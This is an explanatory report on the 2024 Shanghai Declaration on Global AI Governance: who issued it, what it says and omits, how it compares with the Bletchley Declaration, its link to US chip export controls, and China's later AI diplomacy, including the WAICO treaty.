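# The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (2024)

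## What is the Shanghai Declaration, and who issued it?

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (人工智能全球治理上海宣言) is a non-binding statement on how the world should develop and govern artificial intelligence. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and the city's most senior official, released it on 4 July 2024 at the opening of the World AI Conference, China's annual state-backed conference and trade show. The English text in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) is about 1,050 words long, with a preamble, five numbered parts (on development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being) and a closing appeal for support.

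Nearly every sentence of the declaration begins with "we", which makes it read like an agreement between states. Its weight depends on whether governments negotiated the text or the conference's Chinese hosts wrote it themselves. The evidence suggests that the hosts wrote it, which would make it a statement of China's position, although published accounts of its release are inconsistent.

### The World AI Conference and its 2024 edition

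China has held the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai every year since 2018, when President Xi Jinping sent the first edition a letter of congratulation. The central government and the city run it together. For 2024, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) lists nine hosts. Six are central government bodies: the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and technology, and industry and information technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator). The other three are the Shanghai city government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology.

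Much of the event is commercial. The city expected more than 500 companies, including Tesla and Microsoft, to exhibit across more than 52,000 square metres in 2024. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) reports 24 industrial projects worth more than 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) and over 1,300 prominent guests from more than 50 countries.

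For this seventh edition the organisers added a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. CGTN (2024), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, described it as the first edition to emphasise AI safety and governance. The share of forums on those subjects rose, but only from about 8 per cent (10 of 133) in 2023 to 14 per cent (15 of 107) in 2024 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*, 2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and hosted one of the 2024 forums, sees safety's higher status as the larger change, because the new title brought the subject into the opening and closing ceremonies and into talks between ministers.

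Premier Li Qiang, China's head of government, spoke at the opening ceremony before about 1,000 people. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) sets out the three proposals in the speech:

- Countries should deepen cooperation on innovation, through joint research, cross-border flows of data, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains.
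- They should make development inclusive. Li asked for an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment", for help to developing countries with capacity-building (the skills, data, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI) and for cheap AI services for small firms and the public.
- They should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and establish an international mechanism in which all countries can take part, so that AI remains safe, reliable and controllable.

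The first two proposals are mainly about access to technology, and the call for free trade in equipment came while the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The declaration addresses risk mainly in the third proposal.

The ministry named three foreign guests: Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court; Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank; and Gerd Müller, director general of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. None of them could commit a government to anything. Concordia AI reports that China also held a ministerial roundtable of more than 30 nations, which discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, but it does not connect that meeting with the declaration.

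### Who is "we"?

The phrase "we agree" appears seven times in the English text. "We decide" appears once, before a promise to combat the use of AI for manipulating public opinion and spreading disinformation. No list of countries, organisations or people follows. The Chinese text also uses the first person. Zhang Yi, a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, quoted a line beginning 我们相信 ("we believe") in *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识*, an article printed beside Shi (2024).

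Accounts differ on who issued the declaration. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "the conference issued" it. The overseas edition of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, used the same wording in Chinese (大会发布) in an article that also appears as Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024). Xinhua, the state news agency, named no issuer in *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024), writing only that the declaration "was issued at the conference".

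Other reports emphasize Shanghai's role. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) says that the city "also released" the declaration and that Chen "officially released" it at the ceremony. Jin and Qian (2024), in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*, also wrote that Shanghai released "its" declaration. Concordia AI (2024), whose representatives attended the ceremony, reported that Chen "announced" it. Huw Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, attributes the declaration to Shanghai's government in *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (2024).

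Most of these accounts are compatible. Shanghai was one of the nine hosts and its Party secretary, Chen, presented the text, so the conference, the city and Chen can all be correct answers. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) differs by saying "the event adopted" the declaration. "Adopted" implies that the participants made a decision, but neither this article nor any of the other accounts describes a draft, negotiation or vote.

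The timing also makes it unlikely that the participants adopted the declaration. Chen released the text at the opening ceremony, and the forums continued until 6 July, so it cannot have come out of their debates. Foreign governments may have seen a draft privately beforehand, but the organisers gave no hint of this. Two weeks before the ceremony, Shanghai's vice mayor, Chen Jie, presented the programme to the press with a Foreign Ministry director in attendance. The summary of that briefing published by the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality does not mention a declaration.

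The text itself offers better evidence. Its closing paragraph looks forward to "positive responses from governments", scientists, industry and others around the world, which suits a host's proposal better than an agreement governments have just reached. Some of the wording also predates the conference. A pledge to keep AI from terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised criminal groups lists the same three groups, in the same order, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to explaining the declaration's origin. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, Cai (2024) writes that it "was developed to extend and implement" the initiative's principles, but does not identify the drafters.

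Chinese media also treated the declaration as China's own. Zhu's *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (2024), a report on a Shanghai news site, calls it "representing China's stance". Two days after the release, Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) attributed the declaration's contents to China and said attendees from across the world had widely endorsed China's proposal for global AI governance. The people it quotes in support include an American software executive and Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai. Their remarks favour international cooperation in general, and the article names no government that endorsed the declaration.

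Unlike two other documents from the same months, the Shanghai Declaration has no list of parties or co-sponsors. China and France issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in May 2024. On 1 July, three days before the conference opened, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building that, by Huanqiu's count, 143 member states co-sponsored. The safest description of the Shanghai Declaration is that the conference hosts, all of them Chinese state or state-backed bodies, issued it through Chen Jining. None of these accounts supports the claim that countries "signed" it.

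For the 2026 conference, the organisers issued a chair's statement, which implies less agreement than the 2024 declaration because a host can issue one without everyone's consent. Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026) introduces its general views with 大会认为 ("the conference holds"), where the 2024 text used "we agree". It also names the leaders who attended, including the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, but does not present them as parties to the text.

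### What a non-binding declaration can do

A treaty binds states because each of them consents to it, usually by signature and ratification. The Shanghai Declaration has no place for signatures, no clause on entry into force and no procedure for governments to join. No state, including China, would break international law by ignoring it. Even if every country at the ministerial roundtable had endorsed the text, it would have been a political commitment, which other governments could cite in criticism but not enforce.

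The declaration does not change Chinese law either. It calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but gives no regulator a new power to require it. It also asks suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, which they already have to do. By contrast, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers of public chatbots and image generators to register with the government and pass a security assessment. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

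The Shanghai Declaration is clearly what legal scholars call "soft law". Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, quoted in Huanqiu, says global AI governance is shifting from soft law, such as ethical principles, technical standards and voluntary commitments, towards a mixture of soft law and binding rules. Zhang does not say where the Declaration fits.

Soft law is still useful because a host can publish a declaration quickly, without bargaining over each sentence, to put a position on record for other governments to support, amend or quote back. A declaration can also keep phrases in circulation until negotiators need them. The 2026 chair's statement repeats the wording about terrorists, extremists and organised crime, and the demand for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries. But both were already in the 2023 initiative, so their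 reappearance suggests a consistent Chinese position more than any influence from the declaration.

Chinese officials may not have regarded the declaration as the main achievement of that week. People's Daily's *2024 World AI Conference* (2024), a commentary from 9 July, presents the conference as a step in carrying out Xi's initiative and discusses the UN resolution at length, but does not mention the declaration.

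### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually refers to preventing accidental harm, such as when a system fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. "Security" refers to protection against attackers or, in politics, against threats to the state. Translators have to choose between the two, and official translations vary. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on countries to put equal emphasis on "development and security". The English version of the Shanghai Declaration, issued nine months later, has a section headed "Maintaining AI safety".

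Even reports of the same conference translate 安全 differently. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued there that spending on 安全 lagged far behind spending on capability. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reports the argument as one about "AI security", while Concordia AI summarises it as one about "safety".

The word "safety" in the English text is not enough to show a change of policy. Concordia AI points out that the official English translation from the Party's Third Plenum, a major policy meeting held later the same month, also used "safety" where some earlier documents had "security". But the meeting still treated the subject as a matter of national security and public safety, grouping it with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The declaration's part on "safety" is similarly broad. It begins with data protection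 and goes on to hacking, disinformation and terrorism, most of which an English-speaking specialist would call security.

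## What does the declaration say, and what does it leave out?

The Shanghai Declaration has nineteen short paragraphs in five parts. It mentions mining, care for the elderly, biodiversity, data protection and terrorism, and gives few of these subjects more than a sentence. The preamble describes the challenges from AI as "unprecedented", above all in safety and ethics, and sets safety, reliability, controllability and fairness as conditions for developing the technology. Most of the rest lists things to promote. The most pointed clause concerns access to technology, and the main gaps concern the most capable AI systems and the dangers specific to them.

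### Development

Development takes up seven of the nineteen paragraphs, more than any other subject. The first of these promises research on uses of AI in fields such as healthcare, farming and culture, and a later one gives priority to applications in manufacturing, logistics and mining. On jobs, the Shanghai Declaration promises to "closely watch and mitigate" the impact of AI and to improve the quality and efficiency of work done with it, but it names no measure for either.

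Much of this part is about sharing research resources, technology, standards and datasets. The declaration promises to promote "fair distribution of AI infrastructure", which presumably covers data centres and the chips inside them, but it doesn't define the term or explain what share would be fair. Another clause supports the "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law". With that qualification, a government that makes companies pass a security review before they send data abroad could still claim to comply. The same paragraph opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", an unclear phrase that could refer to biased datasets or to datasets that leave out some countries and languages.

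These clauses cover most of what diplomats call capacity-building, without using the term. The declaration promises to train more AI professionals, exchange personnel and raise AI skills "around the world", and its pledges on technology transfer and infrastructure would supply know-how and equipment. None of these commitments singles out poorer countries. The declaration mentions developing countries by name only once, in part 3, which addresses their voice in governance. Xinhua reported at the time that China had used the declaration to advocate AI as a way of strengthening developing nations. That fairly reflects what Chinese officials were saying that week, but it is more specific than the text.

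The end of Part 1 asks all countries to follow a "people-centred approach" and to ensure "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries" in AI. It also encourages each government to write AI laws suited to its own conditions. It says foreign suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to and respect their "economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions and values". On a plain reading, the request for respect means that a company selling a chatbot abroad should avoid answers that offend the host country's political system, even where no law forbids them. The clause could protect a small country from a product that ignores local customs, but it could also help a government that does not want its citizens to read criticism.

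### Safety

The safety section begins with data security and privacy. It commits to promoting data protection rules and making different countries' policies more "interoperable", so that a company complying with one set of rules can more easily comply with another.

The declaration's longest paragraph says that AI systems should be reliable and open to review, monitoring and tracing. It also includes a plan to use AI to prevent AI risks, "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". In the English text from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, that phrase is part of the sentence about using AI as a tool of governance, so it is narrower than a rule that people must supervise every AI system. Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, made the broader point at the conference, saying that AI must always remain under human oversight.

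The declaration encourages countries to pass laws, test AI according to its level of risk and set up ethics reviews for science and technology. It also encourages "more timely and agile" self-discipline in industry, meaning voluntary codes that companies can revise faster than legislators can change a law.

Most of the remaining safety clauses are about people who misuse AI. They cover hackers, makers of malware, terrorists, extremists, organised criminals and anyone who steals or alters personal information. On disinformation, the declaration promises action within "international and domestic legal frameworks". Countries define disinformation differently, so this wording lets each government apply its own definition. The section ends by supporting ethical guidelines that have broad international agreement.

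### Governance, the public and social well-being

Part 3 of the declaration advocates a governance mechanism "of a global scope" and supports the United Nations as the "main channel". It does not say whether the new mechanism would belong to the UN, and "main" leaves room for other bodies. It calls for more representation for developing countries and welcomes cooperation between rich and poor countries and among poor ones. It also says that companies, research institutes and individuals should play their "due roles", but does not describe those roles.

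The declaration includes an agreement to share policies and practices on testing, assessment, certification and regulation with international organisations and professional institutes. This does not extend to mutual recognition of certificates, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests in each market. The declaration also includes an agreement to strengthen accountability, but it does not specify whether the developer, the seller or the user should be held responsible for harm.

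In part 4 the drafters agree to use public consultations and social surveys to "include the public in decision-making on AI". The declaration does not require governments to publish the results or act on them. The rest of part 4 is about teaching the public to understand AI and its dangers. Part 5 describes the benefits of AI for the environment, energy management, healthcare, education and care for the elderly, some of which also appear in part 1.

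### How firm are the commitments?

The verbs in the declaration divide its clauses into three groups:

- Statements of value record an attitude. The drafters "attach great importance to" safety, "respect" each country's right to develop independently and "support" the UN's role.
- Requests, mostly to states, begin with "call upon", "call for" or "encourage". They cover national AI laws, testing, ethics review, industry codes and the equal treatment of countries.
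- Joint undertakings are the largest group and begin with "we agree", "we will", "we resolve" or similar words. They cover research, technology transfer, data rules, cybersecurity, disinformation, the sharing of testing practice, accountability and public consultation.

The declaration thus only requests the more specific regulatory tools, and its undertakings tend to be vague. It uses the verb "promote" twelve times, and a government could claim to be promoting research after funding a single workshop. Three undertakings are definite enough for an outsider to check because they promise to "establish" platforms for technology transfer, mechanisms for spreading AI across industries and mechanisms for public participation. But the declaration doesn't specify a host, members or an opening date for any of these. It also lists no parties, so it is unclear who has made the undertakings.

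In a clause that resembles real regulation, the declaration encourages countries to "establish a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Under such a system, regulators sort AI products by the harm they could do and examine the more dangerous ones more closely. A program that recommends films might need no test, while one that diagnoses cancer might need a clinical trial before sale.

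Countries, not developers, would set up this testing system, and the word "encourage" makes doing so optional. The declaration does not specify how many risk levels to use, how to place a product in one, or what should happen when a product fails. It also says countries should act in light of their own conditions, so one government could test every large language model before release while its neighbour tested only medical software, and both would have followed the clause. The clause sets no deadline, and no institution has the job of checking progress. The closest substitute is the promise in part 3 to share testing practices, which would let officials learn about other countries' systems but not inspect them.

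### "Technical barriers" and US chip controls

Part 1 includes a promise to "avoid technical barriers". In trade policy, the phrase usually refers to product standards and testing requirements that keep foreign goods out of a market. It may mean that here, since the declaration also supports shared standards. But the Chinese term, 技术壁垒, can equally mean "technological barriers", and Chinese state media gave it a more political meaning.

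A Xinhua commentary that Huanqiu republished just after the conference contrasts the declaration's passage on infrastructure and technical barriers with US policy. The commentary first says China firmly opposes a "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙) in AI and using technology monopolies and unilateral sanctions to create barriers to development. After one sentence supporting open cooperation, including free trade in equipment, it quotes the declaration's passage. The commentary's statement of opposition and the quoted passage use the same word for "barriers", 壁垒.

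"Small yard, high fence" was the slogan of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the strategy as strong protection for a small number of technologies that Washington considered critical to national and economic security. The yard is the set of controlled items, and the fence is the restrictions on them. Sullivan defended the policy in October 2024 by saying that the yard was small and that "we're not looking to expand it needlessly", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024).

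Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the US tightened its controls on chip exports to China in stages. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of the A100 and H100, two powerful AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had a slower link between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In 2023 BIS extended the controls to these versions by taking into account a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Nvidia then announced another modified chip for China, the H20, with fewer cores than the H100. The US also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines. These were roughly the controls in place when the declaration came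 out.

That background makes the political reading of "technical barriers" the more convincing one. It fits Li Qiang's call for free trade in equipment and vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu's statement to the conference's main governance forum that China opposed attempts to monopolise AI resources or form exclusionary alliances. Still, a Xinhua commentary is not an explanation from the drafters. The declaration does not mention chips, sanctions, export controls or the United States, and its wording is general enough to apply to barriers that China itself puts up.

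The clause also does not answer the main American argument for the controls. The Congressional Research Service traces them to concern about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using commercial advances in semiconductors and AI for military purposes. If that concern is sound, a fairer distribution of AI infrastructure would also strengthen China's armed forces. A defender of the clause would have to show either that civilian and military uses can be kept apart or that the controls do more harm than good. The declaration does not mention military use and contains nothing to support either claim.

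US policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, according to Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The next month BIS began to judge licence applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). But on 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the controls by remotely using chips in third countries' data centres.

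That rule also requires new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere. The "technical barriers" clause may therefore appeal to more governments now than it did in 2024.

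The complaint has remained prominent at the Shanghai conference. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that in 2025 Li called the short supply of AI chips a bottleneck. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories had reorganised their work around scarce computing power, so the shortage was no longer a crisis. Export controls and US blacklists of Chinese companies were nevertheless the main grievance.

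### What is missing

The declaration does not mention frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the same clauses apply to factory software and to the largest language models. It also does not name loss of human control as a risk. It lists "controllability" twice as a quality that AI should have, but does not describe how people might lose control of a system or how to prevent it. The idea was familiar in Shanghai. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, warned in the same Xinhua commentary that AI out of control could threaten human survival.

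The declaration also doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. Its clause on "illegal activities" would cover a terrorist who used AI to make one, but gives developers no particular reason to test whether their models could help. The omission of military use by states is more surprising, because the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had covered it. The Initiative's Chinese text, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, urges all countries, especially large ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI.

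The declaration also does not mention human rights. It protects privacy and personal information, but it uses the words "right" and "rights" only when referring to countries' equal rights in AI and their right to independent development. Its one explicit demand for an end to "any form of discrimination" is about the treatment of states. If an AI system wrongly refused someone a loan or a job, that person could cite only the declaration's general references to fairness and accountability.

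The declaration also contains no deadlines, budget or duty to report progress. Short declarations often lack these, and a host that wanted wide support had reason to avoid them. Brevity is a weaker excuse for omitting whole categories of risk, since the text mentions logistics and biodiversity.

### Comparison with the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is a fair comparison because it is also short and non-binding. The UK Government published the official text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

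| Subject | Shanghai Declaration | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Data leaks, hacking, disinformation, terrorism and organised crime | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; also disinformation, bias and privacy |
| Developers | Voluntary industry codes; general accountability | A "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of frontier systems, including through testing |
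| United Nations | "Main channel" for governance | Named only in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals |
| National differences | Each country makes its own laws; suppliers respect local systems and values | Approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws |
| Parties | None listed | 28 countries and the European Union |

The Shanghai and Bletchley declarations differ most clearly in how they treat the most advanced models. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and says the risks are hard to predict because people do not fully understand what these models can do. It therefore places a special responsibility on the companies that build them. The Shanghai Declaration has no equivalent, and it addresses its request for risk-based testing to governments.

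The Bletchley Declaration's demands on developers are also weak, however. It only encourages them to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and it gives no one the power to check. Like the Shanghai text, it does not address military use, money or regular reporting. The only date it gives is 2024, when its signatories hope to meet again. It does mention human rights three times, and it refers to AI "capacity building" for developing countries, a phrase that does not appear in the Shanghai text.

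The Bletchley governments planned to work through existing international forums and further AI safety summits, where the host chooses whom to invite. The Shanghai Declaration favors the UN, which would give every member state a seat. This suits developing countries but could slow agreement on technical matters. Both texts leave regulation to national governments, but only the Shanghai Declaration asks foreign suppliers to respect the social systems and values of the countries they supply.

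The Bletchley Declaration ends with an unsigned list of "the countries represented", which includes China, but the UK Government presented the document as an agreement among them. China's government had therefore publicly accepted a warning about catastrophic harm from frontier AI eight months before the Shanghai hosts issued a declaration that contained no such warning.

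## What part does it play in China's AI diplomacy?

The Shanghai Declaration came nine months after China's first general statement on governing AI and two years before 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create an AI organisation. It restates much of the earlier statement. The main Chinese documents that followed repeat some of its wording but do not cite it.

| Date | Step | What it added |
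|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | General principles, including support for discussing a UN institution to govern AI |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | The formal backing of the General Assembly |
| 4 July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | Jobs, public participation, uses of AI in particular industries |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan | Chinese offers of training and joint projects |
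| December 2024 | Group of Friends | A circle of supportive countries at the UN |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | More detailed safety measures, alongside a proposal for a new organisation |
| July 2026 | Chair's statement and WAICO agreement | Clauses on frontier AI, and a treaty |

### What the drafters took from the 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative's English text, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, already called for testing based on risk levels, ethics reviews, and AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It also encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks. The declaration kept all of this and attached the condition about human decision-making and supervision to the use of AI to prevent AI risks.

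The declaration is more demanding than the Initiative on the law of host countries. The Initiative tells suppliers of AI products to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' social systems, but only the declaration asks suppliers to respect those systems, along with local traditions and values.

The declaration is milder than the Initiative on trade. The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and barriers created through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The declaration mentions only avoiding "technical barriers". The Initiative's wording supports the view that "technical barriers" refers to American export controls. The softer version may have suited a conference where Tesla and Microsoft were exhibiting, but the drafters have not explained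 the change.

Four things in the Initiative are missing from the declaration:

- The Initiative has a clause on restraint in military AI.
- It asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".
- It opposes bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.
- It supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI.

It is odd that the declaration leaves out the second point, since Chinese officials kept making it in speeches. Without the fourth point, the declaration has a "main channel" at the UN and a governance mechanism whose form it doesn't specify.

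The declaration covers employment, public consultation, AI education and the distribution of infrastructure, none of which the Initiative addresses directly. It is therefore a fuller guide to what China thinks AI is for, but it is weaker than the Initiative on the most contentious questions between governments.

### Capacity-building at the United Nations

China had more success with capacity-building at the UN, where it won the formal support that the declaration lacks. The United States led the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024 with China's support, then supported China's own resolution in July. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary because the American one was more general and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building. Neither resolution is binding, but each has a clear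 origin and a record of support.

On 25 September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended. Unlike the declaration, the plan separates general goals from what China will do. China promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. It had already held a first workshop with the UN Secretariat in Shanghai, attended by representatives of nearly 40 countries.

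The ten workshops are the only commitment in the plan with a number and a deadline. China said it was "ready" to cooperate on joint laboratories, language data and infrastructure, but gave no amounts.

Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation in AI Capacity Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal circle of countries that promotes a shared cause. China sponsored the July resolution before this Group began work in December 2024, so the Group cannot have tabled it.

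Xi made larger offers when he opened the 2026 Shanghai conference. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists three for the next five years:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for people from developing countries
- centres for AI applications with six regional or political groupings, among them the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS
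- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

These three offers are firmer than anything in the declaration, and an outsider could check them, but they are modest. The training comes to about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. None of the offers includes advanced chips or a guaranteed amount of computing power, which "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" would most obviously require.

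### Safety in the 2025 and 2026 texts

The conference published a second general document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on 26 July 2025. One of its thirteen points is wholly about safety and calls for timely risk assessments, emergency response, sharing information about threats, and more research into making AI systems interpretable, so that people can understand how they reach their outputs. Another point encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", whereas the declaration had only promised to share testing practices.

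The Action Plan shares some of the declaration's weaknesses. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the organisers issued it under the conference's name, rather than the central government issuing it directly, and that they identified no government body to carry it out. The plan also contains nothing specific about frontier AI.

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), issued in July and published in English by Jiemian, warns that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently, put "necessary guardrails" on large language models and deploy frontier models safely. It also says that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, should have defined limits on what they may decide, and that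 their operators should be able to trace what they did.

Events probably influenced the choice of infrastructure as the main example. In a Fudan University report prepared for the same conference, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found flaws faster than people could repair them. In its first month of closed testing, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and software around the world. However, the chair's statement names no model or company.

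The 2026 statement also restores the 2023 demand that AI always remain under human control, which Xi repeated in his speech. That fills two of the declaration's most important gaps on paper. The statement still does not require companies to test their models before release or allow inspections, and it does not mention biological weapons. The 2023 clause on military AI did not return in 2025 or 2026.

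### WAICO and the UN

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference. Few details were available at the time, but Chinese officials said its headquarters would tentatively be in Shanghai. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it.

Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Signing the agreement differs from issuing the declaration because identifiable governments have accepted a text and can now ratify it.

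MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the original signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No major Western democracy signed. But the members include Brazil and Indonesia, large democracies with their own ties to Washington, so they are not a bloc of China's close partners.

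Membership has grown since. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

China's legislature approved ratification of the WAICO treaty on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it. Guo said China would now work to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. WAICO has a treaty and a host, but official accounts give no budget, staff numbers or opening date.

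WAICO's powers look limited. Xinhua reported in July that the agreement sets out the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership rules. It described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. That makes joining easier, but suggests that WAICO will not regulate its members. Its priorities, in order, are capacity-building, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN and a fairer system of global governance.

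WAICO's work on standards may have more lasting effects than its training courses. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems interoperable among WAICO's main functions. If members adopted standards that Chinese products already met, Chinese suppliers would gain an advantage even if no member accepted a binding safety rule. This would depend on who writes the standards, which the published accounts do not explain.

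WAICO also complicates China's position on the UN. In 2023 China supported discussing an AI governance institution within the UN framework, and in September 2024 Wang Yi repeated that a global mechanism should be set up within the UN. Ten months later Li proposed a separate organisation. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, places WAICO outside the UN system.

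Chinese officials present WAICO and the UN as complementary. WAICO's principles include upholding the UN Charter, and one of its stated tasks is to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

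China has also continued to support the UN's work. The 2025 Action Plan and the 2026 statement both back the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. These bodies advise and hold discussions, but neither they nor WAICO amount to the governing institution that China was willing to discuss in 2023. The declaration's vaguer promise of a mechanism "of a global scope" fits more easily with what China eventually built.

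### Do the later texts cite the declaration?

The main later documents in China's AI diplomacy do not cite the declaration. The September 2024 plan cites the UN resolution by number. When foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian explained that plan, he named the resolution, the 2024 Shanghai conference and the first training workshop as earlier steps, but not the declaration the conference had issued. The 2025 Action Plan refers to the Global Digital Compact and its parent agreement, the Pact for the Future, and the 2026 statement refers to the 2024 UN resolution. The ministry's account of Xi's keynote does not mention the declaration either.

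There are practical reasons for this. A UN resolution co-sponsored by 143 states carries more authority with foreign governments than the declaration does, and an initiative in Xi's name carries more authority inside China.

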